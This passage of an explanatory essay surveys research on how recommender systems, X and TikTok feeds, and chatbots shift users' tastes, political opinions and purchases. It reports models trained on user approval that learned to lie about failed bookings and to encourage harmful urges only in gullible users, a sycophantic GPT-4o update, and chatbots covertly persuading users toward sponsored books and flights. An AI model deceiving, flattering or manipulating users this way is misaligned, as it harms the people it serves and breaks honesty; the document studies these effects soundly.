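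Some agents cooperated even without this selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent that gave no weight to future rewards still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. It tended to repeat its actions, so it usually cooperated right after cooperating, and it credited the current action with the reward earned by the previous one.

The same team simulated a news site where seeing an article on a topic raised users' interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw came back less. Agents with population-based training learned to predict clicks sooner than agents without it, and they changed users' interests more and faster. The researchers had built some change into the simulation, but selection among agents added to it. Operators select in a similar way when they A/B test versions of an agent over a month. A company could end up with an agent that changes users' interests even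 though every version looks only one step ahead.

Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating agents among separate groups of users, so that no agent benefits from the changes it causes. This worked in the game but not on the simulated news site.

### What happens with real people

Less evidence comes from real people, and much of it concerns something short of a lasting change in preferences. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on anchoring, people's tendency to shift their judgements towards a number they have just seen. In two of them, people saw a system's rating of a television programme, which the researchers had manipulated, then watched the programme and rated it themselves. Their ratings moved in the same direction as the manipulated ones. The effect depended on how reliable people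 thought the system was, so it wasn't just a response to seeing a high or low number.

These people had watched the programme, so the system changed how they judged something they had experienced. But they gave their ratings immediately afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether they would want similar programmes a month later. The distortion may still last in the system. If an agent predicts five stars and this nudges the viewer into giving five, the agent will count her rating as a correct prediction.

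Recommendations also change what people believe about things they haven't tried. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a field experiment on the film site MovieLens in which users answered questions about films they had not seen. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) reports that recommendations on the site changed users' beliefs about unseen films, and that these beliefs predicted what they later watched. The recommendations changed what users expected from a film, but may not have changed their taste in films.

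Lasting effects are harder to establish, although an experiment on X found that its feed had a lasting effect on whom users follow. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report a large randomised experiment on a short-video platform that was trying to get users to go to bed. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted clips of celebrities urging people to sleep, but only for some users. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and their total use by 2.18 percent. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

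Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign revealed an existing taste. The agent had rarely shown these users celebrity clips, so it had little chance to learn that they liked them. Users responded to the clips during the campaign, and the agent then put more of them in their feeds. This explanation is plausible, but clicks would also have risen if the clips had created the taste. In the example, a user whose liking for B has grown from 0.3 to 0.6 is hard to distinguish from one whose liking was always 0.6 but whom the agent had underestimated. In either case, a week of extra exposure changed the feed for much longer, and it had the opposite effect to the one the operator wanted.

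### Chatbots trained on approval

Language models, the software behind chatbots, can adapt every sentence to the person reading it. Companies have begun to train these models on users' own reactions, such as a thumbs up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might learn from such training. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations with users simulated by other language models, and rewarded replies that got a thumbs up.

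The model learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when it had failed. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and more of those users went ahead. These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a short horizon did not prevent this behavior.

In one test, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

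A hypothetical example shows why training would favour this. Suppose 2 users in 100 approve of harmful encouragement 90 percent of the time and of honest advice 30 percent of the time. The other 98 approve of harmful encouragement 10 percent of the time and of honest advice 60 percent of the time.

| Policy | Expected thumbs up from 100 users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 11.6 |
| Honest advice for everyone | 59.4 |
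| Encourage only the susceptible two | 60.6 |

Targeting brings in only 1.2 more thumbs up than honesty does. That difference can be enough to affect training, but someone watching the average would probably miss it.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in conventional safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model being trained stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a more direct test, with people in the United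 States, Britain and India, that records both the manipulative cues a model uses and the changes in people's beliefs and behaviour.

Real products have since shown milder versions of the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this probably contributed to the problem alongside other changes. Users in the A/B tests had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but the company released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That may well reduce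 flattery, but it also means optimising over a longer horizon, which creates the incentive to change what users want.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a Llama model to earn heart reactions, which users left on about one message in a thousand. In live tests, giving hearts a small weight in training raised the number of reactions by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 percent. The model became more "bubbly", and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the model began to sign off with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

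In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues note that some people may want to defer to the chatbot. None of this work shows a released model singling out susceptible users, as the simulated model did.

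### Safe shifts

If neither a short horizon nor filtering is enough, an operator could measure preference shifts and penalise them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before an agent's release, using a model of users trained on past clicks. They name "safe shifts", ways for tastes to develop that seem unlikely to be a problem, and measure how far the agent takes users from them, without trying to say which shifts are bad. One safe shift is no change from the user's original tastes. The other is natural drift, which is how those tastes would develop if the site showed the user items at random.

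distance = Σₜ E[uₜ(xₜ) − sₜ(xₜ)]

- xₜ is the item she chooses at step t.
- uₜ(xₜ) is the value of that item by the tastes she has under this agent.
- sₜ(xₜ) is its value by the tastes she would have had under the safe shift.
- E takes the average over the possible outcomes, and Σₜ adds up the steps.

The distance is large when a user has come to like things she would not otherwise have liked. To penalise this, Carroll and colleagues train the agent to maximise the sum of three values, which measure her choices against her current tastes, her original tastes and the tastes she would have developed by natural drift. They tested the method on simulated users who behaved more predictably when they had certain tastes, so an agent could gain by moving users towards those tastes.

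| Agent | By current tastes (engagement) | By original tastes | By natural drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon agent got the most engagement, but users gained nothing from their choices when these were judged by their original tastes. The one-step agent also shifted users' tastes, though less. The penalty largely fixed this for the long-horizon agent but cut its engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

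Natural drift is also a weak standard, because random recommendations change people too. In the example with A and B, a random agent would show B about half the time, and after ten showings the user's chance of clicking on it would rise from 0.3 to nearly 0.8. Most of the shift would count as natural. The table applies the three-part sum to the example, using click probabilities as the values.

| Expected clicks over ten showings | Always A | Always B |
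|---|---|---|
| By her tastes at the time | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| By her original tastes | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| By natural drift | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Sum | 15.0 | 15.1 |

Even with the penalty, always showing B scores slightly higher. Putting more weight on her original tastes would reverse the result, but as Kasirzadeh and Evans point out about a similar proposal, a user who takes up politics for reasons of her own would then keep getting a feed designed for her old tastes.

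### Asking users how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that both standards ignore what the user thinks of the change. People have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film, for example, and wish she didn't. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so an agent that kept his tastes fixed would not help him. People also care how their preferences change, and may welcome a taste they chose to acquire but resent the same taste if someone instilled it without their knowledge.

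Ashton and Franklin suggest that an agent tell the user how a recommendation is likely to change her and ask her permission before making it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. They also suggest showing her what the agent thinks she likes, so that she can correct it. Asking permission works better than any fixed standard for the string quartets and the conspiracy theories, because she can agree to one and refuse the other.

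Before asking, the agent would have to predict its effect on her, which requires the sort of user model that Carroll and colleagues have tried only in simulation. She would also be judging a taste she doesn't have yet. A deeper problem, which Ashton and Franklin concede, is that an agent might change her meta-preferences first and then obtain her honest consent to the rest. If her consent increases the agent's reward, the agent has an incentive to learn which wording gets a yes from which users. An operator could reduce that risk by having people write the question and by keeping the answers out of the agent's reward. The operator would also have to respect a refusal, which in the example means giving up 1.9 of a possible 6.9 clicks.

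## What feed algorithms do to political opinions

If a feed can change which clips people like, it might also change their opinions on immigration or a war. Biased search results shifted the views of undecided voters in the laboratory, but people read feeds for months, usually without looking for anything in particular. Critics of political feeds often claim at once that the feed changes users' views, that it favours one side, and that the operator intended this. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a feed can change opinions without anyone planning it, and it can favour one party's posts without changing readers' views.

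Compared with a chronological feed, a ranking algorithm can affect a user's opinions in three ways. It adds posts from accounts she doesn't follow. It pushes other posts too far down for her to reach, so she may no longer see posts from a newspaper she follows. It also introduces her to new accounts, or explicitly suggests them, and those she starts following stay on her list.

Suppose a user follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day, and five of them are conservative. Ten percent of her chronological feed is then conservative. During a few weeks on the algorithmic feed, she discovers and follows three conservative campaigners who each post ten times a day. The algorithm still affects what she sees after she returns to the chronological feed, because she still follows those campaigners, and 40 of the 130 daily posts, or 31 percent, are now conservative.

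### Facebook's early experiments

Facebook tested its influence on voting during the 2010 American midterm elections. It showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with the faces of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) used public voting records to estimate that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through friends who had seen it. A reminder without the faces had no measurable effect. The message backed no candidate, but the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in 2014 that a company could swing a close election, without changing anyone's opinion, by showing such a reminder only to one party's likely supporters.

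For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the positive posts, or some of the negative ones, from the feeds of 689,003 users. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014) report the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts. The changes were around one word in a thousand, and word counts are a rough guide to mood. Facebook had not told these users about the experiment, and the journal later published a notice of concern about their consent.

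### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one, which was the default.

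The researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and kept it. If the algorithm's influence disappeared when someone turned it off, switching it off should roughly reverse the effect of switching it on.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Difference | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
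| Republican-leaning share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | 43.3% | 44.3% | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | 23.4% | 22.4% | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | 41.0% | 40.2% | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | 9.8% | 10.0% | +0.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | 80.5% | 78.9% | −1.6 |

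Switching the algorithm on moved opinion towards conservative positions. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect on policy priorities could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes. The margins of error for the first two outcomes are only two to three points, small enough to rule out a full reversal.

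Neither switch affected people's party identification or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel about their own party and the other one. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may need much longer than seven weeks to change.

To see what the algorithm was doing, the researchers had some participants install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds.

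| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm more than halved the share of posts from news organisations. It slightly raised the share of conservative material, but both feeds still contained about twice as much liberal material as conservative. The sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

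Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. Users who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who had been on the algorithmic feed before the experiment had already had time to follow the accounts it promoted, and kept following them after switching it off.

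This explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again. The number of people following any conservative account rose by only about four in 100, so new follows may explain only part of the effect. Users whom the feed has persuaded about Ukraine may also keep their new opinions whatever they read next.

Self-selection could also explain the asymmetry. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news than those on the default. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as how much they like to control what they see. The finding that switching the algorithm on changed opinions still holds, because the researchers assigned feeds at random within each group. But it comes from the quarter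 of users who had avoided the algorithm, and others might have reacted differently when they first used it.

About 85 percent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed all or most of the time, and the extension confirmed this for 89 percent of the people who installed it. When participants don't keep to their assigned feed, an effect usually looks smaller than it is. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and Independents, with Democrats hardly moving, but the sample was too small to compare groups of users reliably.

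### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known evidence that feeds do not change opinions comes from an experiment during the 2020 American election, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, moved some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users saw more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes, polarisation and knowledge did not measurably change.

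Two companion experiments on Facebook also found no change in political attitudes. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, and the other cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

These results are compatible with the X experiment. Meta's users had been on an algorithmic feed for years, so the chronological-feed experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off, which had no effect on opinion on X either. The Meta experiments do not show how the algorithm affected people when they first used it. As Gauthier and colleagues note, leaving Facebook altogether reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment, and a user who leaves also stops seeing the accounts she has followed there.

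Critics of the Meta research also question whether the algorithmic feed it compared with the chronological one was typical. Around election day, Facebook introduced emergency measures, which its staff called "break glass" measures, to limit misinformation and unrest. Among other things, it gave more weight to its own scores for the quality of news publishers. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimated that these changes, which were in place for much of the experiment, cut the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds by about a quarter.

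The criticism weakens any claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does. It is less damaging to the finding on attitudes, because Guess and colleagues still fairly compared the two feeds that existed that autumn and detected no difference in opinion. Nobody compared the chronological feed with Facebook's ordinary one, which might have produced a different result.

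### Moving hostile posts up or down

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed only the ranking of certain political posts in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, whereas switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their algorithmic feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic actions, and the extension moved these posts down for some users and up for others.

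Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer than a comparison group, while those who saw more became about two points colder. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. Piccardi and colleagues say the shift is about as large as the usual change in American attitudes over three years.

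The experiment shows that the order of posts can affect affective polarisation, although Gauthier and colleagues found no change in it when they switched on X's whole algorithm. The results may differ because the extension targeted the posts most likely to affect how people feel about the other party, while X's algorithm also brings in entertainment and other unrelated posts. Participants gave their ratings during the ten days or soon after, so the effect may have faded later. Since Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking selected more hostile political tweets than a chronological feed, an operator could probably reduce animosity a little by giving such posts less weight.

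### Whether feeds favour one side

Twitter's algorithm gave right-leaning politicians an advantage before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues (2022), some of whom worked at Twitter, compared the platform's algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied.

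Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, investigated why this might happen. Using feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023, they matched 188 right-leaning users with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of these 376 people would see each account in each feed. Musk's account reached 94 people in the chronological feed and 179 in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed showed the Associated Press to 40 fewer people and the New York Times to 33 fewer. For Democrats, Republicans and Independents alike, right-leaning accounts appeared more often than would be expected from whom they followed.

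The researchers then adjusted for other differences between accounts, such as how often they posted tweets that stirred up conflict and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted them. After this, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over politically neutral ones, but left-leaning accounts still had a disadvantage. Right-leaning accounts had posted more such tweets, and Musk had interacted with 99 of these accounts, about twice as many as expected if he had chosen without regard to politics.

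Efstratiou and colleagues infer that the algorithm rewarded these behaviours and connections rather than conservative politics. This may explain most of the tilt, but it doesn't make the feed neutral. If a ranking favours accounts that get the owner's attention, and he gives most of it to one side, that side gains regardless of what the code was designed to do. But the analysis can't establish cause, because Musk may have replied mainly to accounts that were already becoming popular.

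TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so researchers can't easily compare it with a feed of followed accounts. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) instead reports 323 tests with artificial accounts. The researchers trained some accounts on Democratic videos and others on Republican ones, then recorded what TikTok recommended. An earlier version, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), reports that Republican accounts got about 12 percent more videos from their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts got about 7.5 percent more from the opposing side. Because the accounts were artificial, the tests can't show whether these recommendations changed anyone's political opinions.

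### What operators have done on purpose

A feed algorithm can tilt politically without anyone intending it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that X's algorithm promotes whatever engages people. He says that happened to be conservative content in the United States in 2023, but it might be something else elsewhere. This is plausible, especially since the tilt predates Musk's ownership. But an operator that learns of such an effect and keeps the ranking is at least choosing to accept it.

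In its emergency measures of 2020, Facebook deliberately changed its ranking to affect which political news people saw. Its stated aim was to limit misinformation during an election.

The best-documented intervention at X concerns Musk's own reach. On 12 February 2023, his tweet about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than one by President Biden. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that engineers worked overnight and then boosted Musk's tweets by a factor of 1,000. Musk said the team had fixed two faults. One had stopped up to 95 percent of his tweets from being delivered, and the other had penalised large accounts for their total number of blocks, even if that was a small share of their followers. The feeds that Efstratiou and colleagues analysed date from 11 to 27 February, so the reported boost may account for some of his prominence in them.

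Ranking code that Twitter published the next month contained labels for tweets by Musk and for Democratic and Republican users. Efstratiou and colleagues think the company probably used these for testing and monitoring. The labels would let the company check whether a ranking change helped one party, but they aren't evidence that the company tried to help one.

Boosting Musk's posts became more clearly political once he endorsed Trump in July 2024, a year after the X experiment. In a 2024 working paper, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of his posts more than doubled around the time of the endorsement. A change to the algorithm could have caused this, but so could public interest in the endorsement. In July 2025, Paris prosecutors opened a criminal investigation that covers suspected manipulation of X's algorithm. X denied the allegations, called the investigation politically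 motivated and refused to hand over the data prosecutors had requested.

TikTok's staff have also intervened by hand. In 2019 the Guardian published leaked guidelines that required moderators to remove or hide videos about subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, including Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok, replied that the guidelines were no longer in use. In 2023 Forbes reported that employees could use a "heating" button to push chosen videos to a set number of views, and that such videos made up 1 to 2 percent of daily views. TikTok confirmed that it promoted some videos, saying it wanted to vary what people saw and introduce new creators. The reported uses of heating were mainly commercial, such as attracting creators and brands, but the same button would work for political videos.

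In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, because it feared that China's government could use TikTok's algorithm. A joint venture with mostly American investors took over the business on 22 January 2026. Within days, users complained that TikTok was suppressing political posts, including criticism of the immigration agency ICE. TikTok blamed a power outage at a data centre, and Reason (2026) noted that several posts by the National Football League had also shown zero views.

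Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven other researchers examined the complaints in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* They tracked posts containing political and non-political keywords and found that both kinds fell sharply, as they would in an outage. They cautioned that TikTok could have removed or hidden a small number of posts without affecting the overall trends (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). They also couldn't study claims that TikTok had blocked the word "Epstein" in private messages.

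The new owners' control over the algorithm is in dispute. In a May 2026 letter to the joint venture, Senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote that ByteDance still licenses the algorithm to it, the kind of continuing relationship that Congress had meant to end. The venture had promised to inspect the source code and retrain the algorithm on American users' data. Markey objected that TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code, which Oracle, one of the investors, has estimated would take three years to review. Even after a complete review, reviewers might not be able to tell a subtle political adjustment from an ordinary commercial one. Markey also asked which parts of the system the venture would retrain, on what data and by when.

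The Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (16 July 2026) treats the venture as independent of ByteDance, which keeps a 19.9 percent stake, and cites the retraining as a reason not to regard the American app as ByteDance's product. But the opinion decides only whether federal employees may use TikTok on work devices, and it relies on a letter the venture's lawyer wrote in March, before Markey asked his questions. Retraining on American data might remove some of ByteDance's influence over the feed, but it wouldn't stop the new owners from adjusting the feed to suit themselves.

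## Chatbots that recommend products

The traveller who wants a room in Lisbon could ask a chatbot instead of searching a hotel site. The chatbot might describe two rooms in a few sentences, one with a river view that is "worth the extra" and a cheaper one near the station that "can be noisy". If she objects to the price of the first, it can point out that breakfast is included, and if she says her mother is coming, it can mention that the hotel has a lift.

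A high place on a list mainly affects whether people notice an option. A chatbot also affects what they think of it. If a traveler asks for a hotel room, the chatbot might pick two out of 400 to mention, and it writes the descriptions she judges them by. On a results page, a paid placement has its own spot, so the site can label it and she can scroll past it. In a conversation, the promotion may be a favorable adjective, or a warning about noise that the chatbot gives for one hotel and leaves out for another, so removing it would mean rewriting the advice.

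### Choosing an e-book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books chose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced from $2.99 to $10. It ran in January and February 2026, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly selected a fifth of the titles it showed and secretly treated them as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

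One group used an ordinary search page with ten results at a time and two sponsored titles at the top. Everyone else talked to a chatbot that displayed books in a row people could swipe through. It ran on one of five models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. In its plainest version, the chatbot put the sponsored book first and used the catalogue's descriptions. In the other three versions, it was instructed to persuade people to pick sponsored books. In one of these, people saw a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted title. In another, the chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing.

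| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Correct detection | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| The same, with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

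Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time, so placement alone changed few people's choices. If a fifth of participants would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, open-ended persuasion changed the choices of about half of the rest. The five models were about equally persuasive.

Salvi and colleagues also found that the chatbot used superlatives and emotional language far more often for sponsored books than for other books, and that its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. It linked sponsored books to what the user had said about herself, and gave the others caveats or a line or two of flat description. Outright false claims were rare. Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to the alternatives or undersold them. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in response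 to each user, but it suggests that people watching for gushing praise would miss the more influential tactics.

Correct detection in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias were given a score of zero. Most participants scored zero. Under open-ended persuasion, only 22.3 percent reported any bias, though those who did usually named the right books. The quality of the answers may also fall too little to reveal the promotion. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that telling models to include advertisements in their replies lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2 percent.

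The label's effect is uncertain. The share of people who chose a promoted book fell from 61.2 to 55.5 percent. This drop was not statistically significant, but the margins of error are consistent with a true drop of about 12 points as well as with none. Because the same people saw both the label and the warning, the experiment can't separate their effects. The detection rate of 35.1 percent probably also understates how many people saw the labels, since someone who read "Sponsored" and thought it fair would have reported no bias. Even so, more than half of the people who knew about the promotion still chose a promoted book.

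Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it tone down its tactics, and it persuaded fewer people. An operator that wants to avoid notice therefore gives up some influence, at least with these models. But it still gets nearly twice as many sponsored choices as it would with search placement.

### The book or a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the versions. If the chatbot had talked people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the money. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. About one in seven of the people who had kept a book after being persuaded now gave it up.

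This makes it hard to say that the persuasion left people worse off, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created real conviction. But by the same figures, over 60 percent of these keen readers preferred one dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. Most of them cared little which book they got, and people are easy to steer between options they hardly care about. We can't tell from this experiment whether a chatbot could do the same for a mattress or a pension.

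The test also measures how much someone wants a book just after hearing it praised, which is a poor guide to whether they will enjoy it. Chatbot users liked the experience more than search users did, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. Random sponsorship also kept the possible losses small, whereas in a real market a seller may pay for promotion because its product is more expensive or harder to sell.

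On the hidden-influence view of manipulation, the concealed version can be wrong even if nobody loses money. People's second thoughts after debriefing fit that view, since the books had not changed. But the drop was just as large among people who had seen labels throughout, which suggests that hearing a researcher say "manipulation" may itself have put some people off.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

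Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested a gentler instruction in a case where the user clearly stood to lose. They had 23 models act as a travel site's booking assistant. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is normally hidden from users, suggested, but did not require, that the assistant prioritize airlines that paid the site a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the assistant could choose between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at roughly half the price.

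Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of users whose messages suggested a comfortable income and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues gave them the commission rate and the user's wealth, and fitted this formula to their recommendations:

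P(sponsored) = σ(a + b × (c₀ − c₁)/w + g × r × c₁)

- σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- a is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor.
- c₀ is the price of the cheaper flight, c₁ the price of the sponsored one, and w the user's wealth. An extra $700 is 1.4 times the wealth of someone with $500, and a third of a percent of the wealth of someone with $200,000.
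- b is the weight the model puts on that loss to the user.
- r is the commission rate, so r × c₁ is what the site earns, and g is the weight on those earnings.

Most models had a high value of *a* and took some account of the user's loss, but responded weakly or erratically to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, with 100 trials for each combination. The table gives the share of trials in which the model recommended the sponsored flight.

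| Commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

A ranking formula with a revenue term weighs each euro of commission against the user's benefit. This model instead favoured the sponsor because the prompt mentioned sponsors, regardless of how much they paid, and held back mainly when the user couldn't afford the ticket. An operator that wanted a chatbot to weigh revenue as precisely as a ranking formula does would probably have to train it on revenue, which neither team tried.

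Wu and colleagues also tested ten models with sponsors that could do users real harm. The system prompt asked the models to promote payday lenders, which make short and very expensive loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". When a user was in serious financial trouble, nine of the ten suggested these lenders more than 60 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in at most 1 percent of trials, so a model can generally follow an operator's instructions and still refuse this one. But no model did best on every test. When a user asked for help with a mathematics problem, all ten models solved it, but Claude Opus 4.5 then advertised a study service the user no longer needed in 25 percent of its replies. GPT-5.1, which did recommend the lenders, never advertised the study service.

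An operator can't reliably prevent sponsored recommendations by telling the model to put customers first. The instruction reduced them in many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini made more of them, often in over 90 percent of trials.

### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues looked for something users could do. They repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on two older OpenAI models. They then added one of four short requests to the user's message.

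| Added request | Sponsored flight, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

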